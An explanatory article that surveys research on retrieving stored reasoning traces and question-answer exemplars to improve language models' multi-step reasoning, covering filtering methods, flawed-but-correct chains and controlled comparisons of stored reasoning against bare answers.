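# Retrieved examples and stored reasoning traces: when a model's own past reasoning helps with new multi-step questions

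## What are exemplars, question-answer pairs and stored reasoning traces?

A large language model answers a question by extending the user's text (the prompt) with likely words, so its answer depends heavily on what else the prompt contains. One simple way to improve the answer to a hard question is to put solved examples, called exemplars, before it in the prompt. People can write exemplars by hand, or software can retrieve them from a collection of past questions. The model's own earlier reasoning can supply the solutions in that collection. It is hard to tell when this reasoning improves accuracy on new multi-step questions, because experiments tend to vary several things at once.

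### Examples in the prompt

In-context learning means learning from examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's language model GPT-3, established most of the terms used to describe it. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. Few-shot prompts for GPT-3 typically had 10 to 100 examples, since the model could read only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time. In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so its effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. In fine-tuning, by contrast, developers adjust the weights on thousands of examples of a task.

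The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a list of word pairs: sea and *la mer*, oysters and *huître*, window and *la fenêtre*, then cheese and a blank. A capable model fills in *fromage*, although the prompt doesn't mention translation. "Learning" may be too strong a word, because Brown and colleagues left open whether a model picks up something new from the examples or only recognises a task it saw in training. It is similarly unclear whether a model given stored reasoning takes a method from an old solution or simply copies from it.

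Prompts made only of questions and answers worked poorly for questions that, unlike word pairs, need intermediate steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put those steps, called a chain of thought, between the question and the answer in each example. In one exemplar, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The plain version gives only the answer, 11, while the longer version first works out that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. After reading the longer version, a large enough model writes out steps for the next question before answering it. Wei and colleagues began the use of hand-written reasoning exemplars, composing eight and using the same eight on all but one of their arithmetic benchmarks.

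That work belongs to a period when models needed some prompting to show their steps. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (Wu, Sachan and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now train reasoning models to write out long reasoning before every answer. Experiments must determine whether such models still gain from examples, but the models have made reasoning text plentiful. They produce a long text for every question they answer, and anyone can save it if the developers expose it.

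### One solved question, stored in three forms

In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) write an exemplar as a triple (x, r, a) of question, reasoning and final answer. A few-shot prompt is then a series of these triples followed by a new question.

A question might ask what 12 pens cost with 10% off if three cost £2. Twelve pens make four groups of three, the groups cost £8 at £2 each, and 10% off leaves £7.20. A store, or collection of saved examples, could hold this in any of the following forms.

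| Form | What the store holds |
|---|---|
| Question-answer pair (x, a) | The question about the pens; £7.20 |
| Reasoning trace (x, r, a) | The question; "12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups. 4 × £2 = £8. 10% of £8 is 80p, and £8 − 80p = £7.20."; £7.20 |
| Three sub-questions | How many groups of 3 are there in 12? 4. |
| | What do 4 groups cost at £2 each? £8. |
| | What is £8 with 10% off? £7.20. |

The trace in the table is tidy. A reasoning model's raw working, called its thinking trace, may run to thousands of words, with false starts and re-checks, before it reaches the same £7.20. Splitting a question into sub-questions is called decomposition, and the sub-questions can be specific or general. Wu and colleagues remove the particular calculations and give each sub-question a short description of a procedure. In their style, the first description would read something like "divide the number wanted by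 the number in a group", without the numbers 12 and 3.

Now a later question arrives: pencils cost 5 for £3, so what do 20 cost with 25% off? The old answer is useless here. The steps carry over: 20 ÷ 5 = 4 groups, 4 × £3 = £12, and £12 less a quarter is £9. The model that has to answer the new question is the solver. If it reads only the question-answer pair, it has to work out for itself how £7.20 came about. The full trace spells the method out, but it also contains numbers that belong to the pens, and a solver that copied the £8 and took 25% off would answer £6. (The 4 happens to be right for both questions, so copying that number would do no harm and nobody would notice.)

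### Finding the right example

Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, search collections of 59,000 and 114,000 traces, and Wu and colleagues' store holds about 32 million sub-questions with their procedures. A retriever picks items from a store for a new question, usually by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a text (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026). A separate model computes it and is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together.

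The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the numerator is 0, so the similarity is 0. The measure runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction, so doubling every number in a vector doesn't change it.

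In an experiment on mathematics problems in *GitOfThoughts* (2026), near-duplicates (stored questions so close to the new one that a solver can copy the answer) had a similarity of about 0.85 or more. Problems with the same method but different numbers, like the pencil and pen questions, had a similarity of 0.72. Problems that shared only a subject, or nothing at all, were at 0.22 or less. These figures are for one embedding model and one set of problems, and another embedding model would put the boundaries elsewhere.

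Embeddings made large stores practical because each text has to be embedded only once, however many others it is compared with. BERT, a language model, compared two sentences by reading them together, so finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million runs and some 65 hours. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) adapts BERT to compute a separate embedding for each sentence, which takes about 5 seconds for all 10,000. Comparing the embeddings by cosine similarity adds a hundredth of a second.

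*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the name retrieval-augmented generation to looking up facts before answering. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, applied the idea to the examples in a prompt. They found that GPT-3's accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews ranged from 86.9% to 95.8% across five random sets of examples. To choose examples better, they embedded the new question and every question in a training set, ranked the training questions by their cosine similarity or distance to the new one, and put the k nearest, with their answers, in front of it. The stored items were pairs of an input and a correct output with no reasoning, since retrieved exemplars began a year before chain-of-thought prompting.

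Stored reasoning traces are also a form of memory for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this memory in terms of three operations: forming, revising and retrieving entries. Arabzadeh and colleagues build their collections once, before any test question arrives, so they skip the revising step.

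### Four choices behind every exemplar

Anyone who prompts with reasoning exemplars has to decide who writes the reasoning r, how much of it to keep, whether every question gets the same examples, and how to check that the examples are correct. In principle, these choices are independent.

The writer of r may be a person, as with Wei and colleagues' eight exemplars, or a model. The survey *Igniting Language Intelligence* by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) defines r as either handwritten or sampled from the model after an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". If the solver wrote r earlier, r is an own trace, but another model can also write it. Arabzadeh and colleagues had Gemini-2-thinking, a Google reasoning model, solve the stored problems, and then gave its traces to GPT-5 and other models. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compares chains from the solver, chains that came with the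 dataset and chains from stronger models. Yasunaga and colleagues use no store. They instruct the solver to make up three related problems, solve them and then solve the real one, all in a single response.

Stored examples range from question-answer pairs, which keep none of r, to full traces, which keep all of it. Arabzadeh and colleagues test several options in between. They cut traces into chunks of 512 tokens, and they also have a small model rewrite each trace as a clean list of steps, as its central idea, or as a set of likely mistakes with ways to avoid them. Wu and colleagues get about ten procedures from each trace, with an average length of 208 tokens.

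Wei and colleagues used the same examples for every question, while Liu and colleagues retrieved examples separately for each one. A prompt can also use examples drawn at random for each question, a useful control for testing whether similarity matters or whether any fresh examples would work as well.

A person can check a trace for correctness by reading the working through. If the stored questions come with an answer key, a program can throw away every trace that ends in a wrong answer. Without a key, one can sample several answers to the same question and keep a trace that leads to the most common one. Li and Qiu (2023) use this kind of majority vote to fill the store in *MoT*. All the automatic checks test only the final answer, a, and *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) objects that a right answer does not guarantee that the saved reasoning produced it. In the pens example, suppose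 a model multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6, takes 10% of 12 to get 1.2, and adds the two. The result, £7.20, is right, so the trace passes any test of its final answer, but the same method applied to the pencils gives 15 + 5, or £20, which is wrong. Such accidents were rare on the word problems tested in 2022, when Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that ended in the right answer and found that two had got there by coincidence.

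### Two contrasts that studies mix up

An example's reasoning r can be hand-written or the model's own, and the examples can be fixed or retrieved for each question, so there are four combinations, all of which exist. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested two of them in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*. Their method, Auto-CoT, sorts a dataset's questions into clusters, has the model write a chain for one representative question from each, and uses that set of examples for every question, so the reasoning is the model's own and the examples are fixed. In a separate trial, they retrieved similar questions with hand-written reasoning from annotated training sets.

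| | Same examples for every question | Examples retrieved for each question |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote r | Wei and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues' trial with annotated chains |
| The solver wrote r | Zhang and colleagues' Auto-CoT | Li and Qiu |

Comparisons along the diagonal are common, and they change two things at once, while a comparison within one row or column changes only one. Li and Qiu, for instance, compared retrieved traces that the model had written itself with a few fixed, ready-made demonstrations. Any difference could come from the model's authorship of the traces, their similarity to the new question, or both. Their test of whether r matters has a similar flaw, because the version without reasoning in the examples also had the solver answer without writing out steps. One of their variants is a cleaner comparison because it changes only the filter, replacing the majority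 vote with the dataset's true answers.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of who wrote the chains from the effect of how they were chosen. On the arithmetic dataset MultiArith, they compared fixed hand-written chains with chains the model had written itself, either retrieved by similarity or drawn at random. Comparing retrieved with random chains is a fair test of similarity, because the same model wrote both. For human-annotated chains, though, they had to use two other datasets, GSM8K and AQuA, whose training sets came with worked solutions, so that comparison did not test annotated and model-written chains on the same questions. The model's chains were also unchecked and many were wrong, so the comparison of human and model reasoning partly compared right examples with wrong ones.

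## How does a model build a store of its own correct reasoning?

A model can write a chain of thought for any question, but some of its chains will be wrong, so a store needs a way to sort the good ones from the bad. This is fairly easy with an answer key. Li and Qiu designed their method, Memory-of-Thought, for the harder case of having many questions and no answers. They ran it in 2023 on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, but the procedure is simple enough to serve as the standard case.

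### Memory-of-Thought, step by step

Before any test question arrives, the model reads a large set of unlabelled questions (questions without answers) and writes 16 separate chains of reasoning for each one, prompted by a few worked examples. Li and Qiu set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, to a high value of 1.2 because they wanted the chains to differ.

A program then reads the final answer from each chain and takes a majority vote. The vote relies on the idea that sound chains reach the same answer by different routes, while flawed ones end at different answers. The program keeps one chain, picked at random from those that reached the winning answer.

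Some majorities are narrow, so the next step throws out the questions on which the chains disagreed too much. Li and Qiu measure disagreement with the entropy of the answers:

$$u=-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of chains that gave answer i. If every chain gives the same answer, u is 0, and it grows as the answers spread out. Suppose ten chains produce three different answers, split 8/1/1. With natural logarithms (the unit is then called a nat), the entropy is

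$$u=-(0.8\ln 0.8+0.1\ln 0.1+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.18+0.23+0.23=0.64$$

For a 4/3/3 split, the three terms are 0.37, 0.36 and 0.36. They add up to 1.09, just under the maximum for three answers, which is ln 3, or 1.10.

Li and Qiu discard questions with an entropy above 0.3, which would rule out both of these questions, even the one where eight chains out of ten agreed. With their 16 chains, they would keep a question with a 15/1 split, which has an entropy of 0.23, but not one with a 14/2 split, which has an entropy of 0.38. In effect, at most one chain in 16 can give a different answer. A simpler method uses only the most common answer's share of the votes, but it treats 8/2 and 8/1/1 splits alike, whereas their entropies are 0.50 and 0.64. On DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions need some calculation, the chains kept by the entropy filter were slightly more accurate than those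 kept by the vote-share filter when both discarded the same number of questions.

Each question that passes the filter is stored with a reasoning chain and an answer. The filter removes many more questions when the material is hard. For AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the model wrote about 1.56 million chains for 97,467 questions, and only 19,334 questions passed, roughly a fifth. For ComV, which asks which of two sentences makes no sense, 9,003 out of 10,000 passed. The store therefore favours questions that the model already answers consistently, which are probably not the ones where it most needs help.

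For each new question, the program retrieves four saved items, one from each of four clusters in the store, with the model making the final choice within each cluster. The program adds these items to the prompt as examples, and the model answers the new question with a chain of reasoning in the same format.

The solver now answers only once, because the voting took place in advance. Li and Qiu also tried voting at test time, and the benefit of the store was a little smaller on some datasets. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the lead over fixed examples was 2.3 points with a single answer and 1.2 points with a vote over 16 answers (at temperature 0.7). On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, the lead didn't shrink.

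Saved chains can also serve as training data. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) fine-tunes a model on its own chains that reached the right answer, has the improved model write new ones, and repeats the process. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights but no retrieval afterwards. A store also works with models that users can only query, and its owner can delete a bad chain at any time.

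### Checking against known answers

Many datasets include final answers but no reasoning. The model's chains can then be checked against those answers, so no vote is needed. Automate-CoT, introduced in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (Shum, Diao and Zhang, 2023), has the model write one chain per question and keeps only the chains whose answer matches the dataset's, until it has a pool of 100.

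The program then chooses a fixed set of four to eight exemplars from the pool. Every chain in the pool has a probability of being drawn for each position in the prompt. The program draws combinations, tests the solver with each on 100 training questions, and raises the probabilities of the chains in the better combinations. It keeps the combination with the best accuracy on 100 further questions. With a 2022 version of GPT-3, the chosen exemplars averaged 70.6% accuracy over eleven tasks, against 68.0% for hand-written ones. A pool of only ten chains was too small for the chosen exemplars to beat the hand-written ones.

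*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to programs that call a language model several times. Its bootstrapping procedure runs the program on training questions, records the inputs and outputs of every call, and keeps the record if the final output passes a test the user has written. A program for questions that need two look-ups might write a search query, read the results, write a second query and then answer. If the answer is right, both queries become examples for their own steps, although nobody labelled any queries as good.

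A test that checks only part of the output can let unintended behaviour into the stored examples. Khattab and colleagues found a harmless case on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a program meant to answer without any reasoning. Their test checked only the last number in the output, so it also passed outputs in which GPT-3.5 had put its working in the answer field. Those outputs became exemplars, and the model learned to do the same. Accuracy on the development questions rose from 24.0% with no examples to 44.0%, and to 64.7% when the improved program wrote the next batch of exemplars.

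For factual questions, Khattab and colleagues show a stricter test that also requires the answer to appear in a passage the program retrieved.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Shum and colleagues state that their filter assumes a model must reason correctly to answer correctly. This looked nearly true on the easy word problems of 2022, where Wei and colleagues found that only two of 50 correct answers were reached by coincidence from faulty reasoning. The assumption has held up less well on harder questions.

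Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had people read solutions in which a small model reached the right answer to a competition problem, and sort those with flawed reasoning into six types. The most common flaw was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. One of their illustrations simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the two sixes, which gives the correct value, 1/4, so checking only the final answer would miss the error.

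How many unsound chains pass a check of the final answer depends first on how easy the answer is to guess. If a model reasons soundly on 60% of a set of yes/no questions and guesses on the rest, half of its guesses will be right. So 80% of its chains pass, and a quarter of those are lucky guesses. When the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, as in the American competition AIME, a blind guess almost never passes.

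Yet Mang and colleagues also found many flawed chains on AIME. When they made the small model answer without any reasoning steps, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for between 33% and 73% of the problems on their four benchmarks. The figure was 83% for problems where the chain had jumped to the correct result without deriving it, and 63% for the other flawed chains. They suspect that the model had partly memorised answers during training and could then recall the correct result when its derivation failed.

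*Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) reports results for eight models on 50 problems each. In 21 of the 400 attempts, the answer was right but the solution was wrong. A filter that kept every attempt with a right answer would keep 211, so about one in ten of the stored reasoning chains would be unsound. For OpenAI's o3-mini it would be two of 42, and for the much weaker Mixtral 8x7B it would be all four. Some of the questions asked whether something was possible, and a model could correctly answer "no" for a bad reason. The filter would also discard six attempts in which the solution was right except for a small calculation error.

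Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning, though less often. Mang and colleagues assembled 32 questions on which all of the small model's right answers had come from unsound reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. Four of GPT-5's 29 right answers had flawed reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. The questions were picked to provoke this fault, so the rates should be lower on ordinary questions.

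Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem of flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked chains by hand as they increased the number of samples per question. Accuracy rose whether they judged the final answer or the whole solution, but the gap between the two measures remained. The share of flawed chains among the right answers also grew with the difficulty of the dataset. This matters for a store, because worked examples ought to help most on hard questions. Memory-of-Thought doesn't filter out these flawed chains, since it picks its chain at random from all those that reached the winning answer.

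### Confidently wrong majorities

A majority vote lets through all of the above and also wrong answers, because it catches a mistake only if the chains go wrong in different ways. Zhang and colleagues describe a mistake that GPT-3 made repeatedly. A chef has to cook 15 potatoes, has already cooked 8, and needs 9 minutes for each. How long will the rest take? The answer is 7 × 9 = 63 minutes, but the model answered 135, the time for all 15. It misread "the rest" the same way in similar questions with 9 and 13 potatoes. If a model misreads a phrase nearly every time, its 16 chains will agree, the entropy will be close to zero, and the wrong chain will enter the store as one of the most trusted.

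Such mistakes also cluster among similar questions. GPT-3 got 128 of the 600 MultiArith questions wrong, and when Zhang and colleagues sorted all 600 into eight groups of similar questions, it had got 52.3% of one group wrong. When GPT-3 then read its own unchecked chains for the most similar questions, it still failed on 46.9% of the 128, because several of those chains contained the same mistake. With chains for random questions, it failed on only 25.8%.

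Auto-CoT relies on the variety of its groups rather than checking answers. It takes one exemplar from each of eight groups, so a bad group can supply only one. Within each group it prefers questions near the middle with at most 60 tokens and a chain of at most five steps, on the grounds that short chains are less often wrong. On MultiArith it scored 92.0%, about the same as the 91.7% for hand-written exemplars, and accuracy didn't fall much even when half of the exemplars were wrong. Memory-of-Thought gets some of the same protection by taking its four exemplars from four different groups.

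Even after a better model checks the store, wrong entries can remain overrated. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that save past attempts with grades assigned without an answer key. A good second checker must grade accurately, and its errors must also be unrelated to those in the original grades. In the stores studied, stronger models graded more accurately than the original grader but tended to overrate the same wrong entries. Neither models from a different family nor panels of several judges removed this overlap.

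The damage is worse if the solver's input includes the grades, because the solver will give more weight to a wrong attempt with a high grade. Retrieval by similarity alone doesn't favour overrated entries.

Asadolahi and colleagues measured the effect on BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns questions into database queries. The agent got 52.4% right without memory and 54.0% with a store it had graded itself. It reached 56.9% when a separate signal, which also worked without the correct answers, lowered the grades of overrated entries. The self-graded store therefore gave only about a third of the gain that the corrected store did.

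### Running the code

Running a query or program tests it without relying on the model's own judgment. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) builds a store of corrections in this way. For example, a question might ask for people aged at least 18 while the model's query asks for age > 18. The system tries age >= 18 on the same data, and if the result improves, it can save both versions, their results and the condition for applying the correction, which here is that the question includes the boundary value. A later question about people strictly over 18 should not trigger the correction.

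Running a query, too, checks only the result, so a wrong query can pass. If nobody in the database is exactly 18, a query that wrongly includes or excludes 18-year-olds returns the same people as the right one. Without an expected result to compare it with, a query that answers a different question can also pass, as long as it runs without an error. Wang and colleagues point out that formal proofs, in which a program checks every line, avoid the problem of right answers from wrong steps. Someone still has to translate the question into the formal language correctly.

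### What errors in the store cost

Li and Qiu measured the effect of the vote's mistakes by building a second version of the store, filtered using the datasets' true answers. They compared both versions with chain-of-thought prompting that used fixed examples. The scores below are accuracy, except on DROP, where they are F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers. The average covers all ten datasets.

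| | Fixed examples | Store checked by the model's own vote | Store checked with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 65.5 | 69.2 | 71.3 |
| DROP (reading with calculation) | 57.6 | 65.7 | 71.0 |
| FactCK (judging factual claims) | 80.6 | 82.2 | 86.6 |
| ANLI-A3 (does one text follow from another?) | 52.3 | 55.2 | 55.4 |
| ComV (which sentence makes no sense?) | 94.5 | 95.5 | 94.6 |

The 2.1-point gap between the two stores is roughly the loss from not having an answer key. That loss is smaller than the 3.7 points the self-checked store gained over fixed examples, though part of that gain comes from choosing examples for each question. The loss ranges from more than five points on DROP to none on ComV, where the vote kept nine questions in ten and the self-checked store's small lead is probably noise. A perfectly clean store could score higher than 71.3, since checking against true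 answers also lets through chains with bad steps.

Leaving out the entropy filter reduced performance more. Without it, the model saved the majority answer for every question, however narrow the majority. It then did slightly worse on some datasets, including OpenBookQA and FactCK, than it did with fixed examples and no store.

### Checking the steps themselves

Since 2025, several groups have tried to judge a reasoning chain by its individual steps. Some of their methods need reference material, such as the known intermediate answers that *PathFinder* (2025) uses for questions that take several look-ups. *PathFinder* discards any chain that misses one of these answers. A language model then reads the remaining chains and discards any with a step that introduces unsupported information or contradicts an earlier step.

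Mang and colleagues use a model to grade each whole solution against a list of criteria written for that problem. Using the grades as a training reward cut unexplained jumps to the right result by 71%. The same grades could be used to choose which solutions to store, but every stored question would need its own list. Without such a list, language models were poor at judging reasoning in early 2025. When Wang and colleagues compared several models with human readers, even GPT-4o often failed to spot flawed chains of reasoning.

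*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) uses no references and extends the vote from answers to steps. It samples several chains for one question and collects the terms that are important in most of them. It then scores each step by its overlap with that list and removes any step whose score is more than one standard deviation below the average. This should catch a step that brings in something no other chain mentions. It can't catch the potato mistake, because the chains share the wrong reading, and it may remove a correct but unusual step.

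There is some evidence that correct steps make right answers more likely. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) studied models that write down related facts before answering factual questions. Choosing reasoning chains that stated any facts, true or false, raised expected accuracy by 8.2% on one benchmark and 2.6% on another, relative to no selection. Choosing only chains whose facts were true raised it by 12.2% and 5.1%. Each chain was written for the question being answered, so the test doesn't show how much a false step in a stored example would reduce accuracy on a different question.

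The agents in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) save general lessons instead of whole reasoning chains. A model reads the record of a successful or failed attempt and lists the decisions that mattered. For each decision, it must describe later events that show the decision caused the success or failure. A lesson based on a lucky guess should be harder to support this way, although a model also writes the evidence.

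## Does retrieving the reasoning help more than retrieving only questions and answers?

A reasoning trace takes up far more of a prompt than an answer does. Arabzadeh and colleagues search two stores, and the traces in the smaller one average 1,641 words, while an AIME answer has at most three digits. Anyone who has saved both reasoning and answers needs to know whether the extra text raises accuracy.

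In a fair test, the same solver receives the same stored questions with and without the reasoning r, and works through the new question step by step in both cases. Four experiments come close to this. In three, changing only r made an average difference of less than three points. In the fourth, on AIME problems, the difference reached 12 points for one solver, but that experiment compared the traces with written solutions, which also contain reasoning.

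### Memory-of-Thought without the stored reasoning

The full version of Memory-of-Thought, in which GPT-3.5 reads examples with reasoning and then reasons for itself, averaged 69.2 over ten datasets. Li and Qiu also tested a version that removed the reasoning from the examples, leaving only question-answer pairs. A model tends to copy the format of its examples, so GPT-3.5 answered without reasoning first, and the average fell to 62.7. Another version kept the reasoning in the examples but began the model's response with "The answer is", so the model again answered without reasoning first. It averaged 63.1.

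Removing the reasoning from the examples also stopped the solver from reasoning, so either change, or both, could have caused the fall from 69.2 to 62.7.

| | Solver answers at once | Solver reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Examples without reasoning | 62.7 | not run |
| Examples with reasoning | 63.1 | 69.2 |

Only the two scores in the left-hand column isolate the effect of stored reasoning, and they differ by 0.4 points. When the examples included reasoning, letting the solver reason as well added 6.1 points. The empty cell matters most to someone building a store, because it would show how well the solver does when it reasons for itself but the store holds only questions and answers.

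Other results from the same experiment help estimate the missing score on AQuA, the algebra dataset. The full version scored 54.1 there, and the pairs-only version scored 27.0. With no examples, GPT-3.5 scored 27.7 when it answered at once and 51.7 when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Unless question-answer pairs would have lowered the step-by-step score, the stored reasoning added at most 2.4 points, the difference between 54.1 and 51.7.

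The 0.4-point difference averages mixed results. When the solver answered at once, stored reasoning raised its score on WikiQA, a set of factual questions, from 53.9 to 64.3, but lowered its average on the other nine datasets by 0.6. WikiQA scores may be erratic under these conditions, since GPT-3.5 scored 52.6 with no examples but 32.5 with fixed question-answer pairs. On OpenBookQA, the pairs-only version did best of the three, scoring 84.2 against 82.3 for the full version.

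Retrieving only questions and answers also helped. Solvers that answered immediately averaged 62.7 with retrieved question-answer pairs and 57.6 with fixed pairs, a gain of 5.1 points. The full version gained 3.7 points over fixed examples with reasoning.

Li and Qiu conclude that the model must reason explicitly to make full use of what it retrieves. Their figures support this for GPT-3.5 but do not show whether the retrieved text needs to contain any reasoning.

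### Bare answers for a solver that reasons

*GitOfThoughts* includes the missing combination, although it mainly compares ways of storing an agent's memory. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the competition-mathematics benchmark MATH. For each question, a retriever picked the three most similar problems from a store of 2,000 other MATH problems, along with the worked solutions that come with the dataset. The baseline prompt had no examples but already asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers then varied the text placed before the question.

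| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Change from no examples | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 66.6 | | |
| Three fixed worked examples | 67.0 | +0.4 | −2.4 to +3.4 |
| Retrieved questions with worked solutions | 68.2 | +1.6 | −1.4 to +4.6 |
| Retrieved questions with answers only | 67.6 | +1.0 | −2.2 to +4.2 |
| Retrieved lessons without answers | 66.2 | −0.4 | −3.4 to +2.6 |
| No examples, majority vote over five answers | 70.0 | +3.4 | +0.6 to +6.2 |

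Worked solutions scored 0.6 points higher than answers alone, a difference of three problems out of 500. The lessons, short statements of a general method that a model had extracted from each solution, scored two problems lower than using no examples.

The intervals come from a paired bootstrap, which draws 500 problems at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and computes the difference between two prompts on that draw. It repeats this many times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the differences. If the range includes zero, chance could explain the result. Only the majority vote, which uses no stored text, has a range entirely above zero.

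The width of an interval also gives a rough idea of how often the examples changed an outcome. Suppose the examples turn b problems from wrong to right and c problems from right to wrong, out of n. The standard error of the change in accuracy is then roughly

$$\text{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

For the worked solutions, the interval extends 3.0 points either side of the estimate. That is 1.96 standard errors, so one standard error is about 1.5 points, or 7.7 problems. This makes b + c, the number of problems whose outcome changed, just under 60, or nearly 12% of the total. Since the net gain was eight problems, the solutions must have changed about 33 answers from wrong to right and about 25 from right to wrong. Some of those changes would probably have followed from any alteration to the prompt.

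An experiment of this size can rule out a large benefit from worked solutions on these problems, but it can't distinguish a benefit of two points from none. Confirming a gap of 0.6 points between solutions and answers alone would take an interval about a fifth as wide. Because intervals shrink with the square root of the number of problems, that would require some 12,500 problems.

The stored solutions were also a mild form of reasoning, since they were short and finished and no model wrote them. The researchers note that they didn't test full reasoning traces or leading models. Most of the retrieved problems had little in common with the new ones, with similarities of about 0.1 to 0.5. The same solver did gain a great deal when the retrieved problems were near-duplicates.

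### One chain of thought for every example

Three examples may be too few to teach a method. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* used up to 128, each with the reasoning chain that came with the dataset. The prompts used the same set of examples for every question instead of retrieving new ones each time. The experiments tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two open reasoning models from Alibaba, on the geometry questions from MATH.

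To find out whether the solvers used the reasoning, the researchers kept every question and answer but replaced all the reasoning chains with the one from the first example. A question about the area of a circle might have the right answer but a solution about the angles of a triangle. The prompt is still long and still looks like a series of solved problems, but only the first solution matches its question.

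| Solver | Chains in the examples | 16 examples (%) | 128 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | The right chain for each question | 57.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | The first example's chain throughout | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | The right chain for each question | 66.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | The first example's chain throughout | 67.0 | 70.6 |

With 16 examples, the smaller model scored the same with both sets of chains, and the larger one scored slightly higher with the wrong ones. With 128 examples, the wrong chains lowered the smaller model's score by 1.3 points and the larger one's by 2.5, or six and twelve of the 479 problems in the geometry test set.

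The researchers take the losses as evidence that a reasoning model picks up procedures from the examples once it has enough of them. Both models lost accuracy, which supports this, but the losses are no bigger than the differences caused by reordering the examples. When the researchers put the same kind of 128-example prompt into four different orders, Qwen3-14B scored between 71.8% and 74.3%, a spread of 2.5 points. It scored 70.6% with wrong chains, below all four, so some of that loss is probably real. The evidence from Qwen3-8B is weaker, because its accuracy on number theory problems with 128 examples had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across five random orders, slightly more than the 1.3 points it lost here.

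Going from 16 to 128 examples raised Qwen3-8B's score by about nine points with the right chains and about eight with the wrong ones. Qwen3-14B gained about seven points with the right chains and three and a half with the wrong ones. At least half of the benefit of more examples therefore didn't depend on each question having its own solution. That part may have come from seeing more questions of the same kind with their answers, learning the expected form of an answer, or having a long mathematical text in the prompt.

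The experiment compares right chains with wrong ones, so it doesn't measure how much right chains help compared with no chains. If 127 irrelevant solutions confuse a solver, bare question-answer pairs would do better than the wrong chains did, and the stored reasoning would add even less than 2.5 points. But the repeated chain is a sound geometry solution and may have helped by showing how to set one out, in which case the stored reasoning could add more. A third prompt with no chains would have settled this.

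The solver's own reasoning mattered more than the stored reasoning. When the researchers turned off both models' thinking mode, keeping the right chains and 128 examples, accuracy on geometry fell from 73.1% to 65.8% for Qwen3-14B and from 67.0% to 62.6% for Qwen3-8B. These drops were about three times as large as those caused by the wrong chains. Similarly, in Memory-of-Thought, GPT-3.5's own steps added 6.1 points and the stored ones added 0.4. The exception was DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels, on which Qwen3-14B scored 72.7% with thinking mode on or off.

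### A store of 59,000 thinking traces

In both MATH experiments, the stored reasoning was short and tidy. Arabzadeh and colleagues tested whether raw thinking traces work better. They took the traces from a collection that Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) assembled in *s1* to train a reasoning model.

That collection has 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half are mathematics problems from websites. The rest include AIME problems from 1983 to 2021, olympiad questions in mathematics and the sciences, and questions from the SAT and the LSAT, two American admissions tests. Another 182 come from the probability section of Stanford's qualifying exams for PhD students in statistics. Muennighoff and colleagues sent each question to a Gemini thinking model and stored it with the model's thinking trace and written solution.

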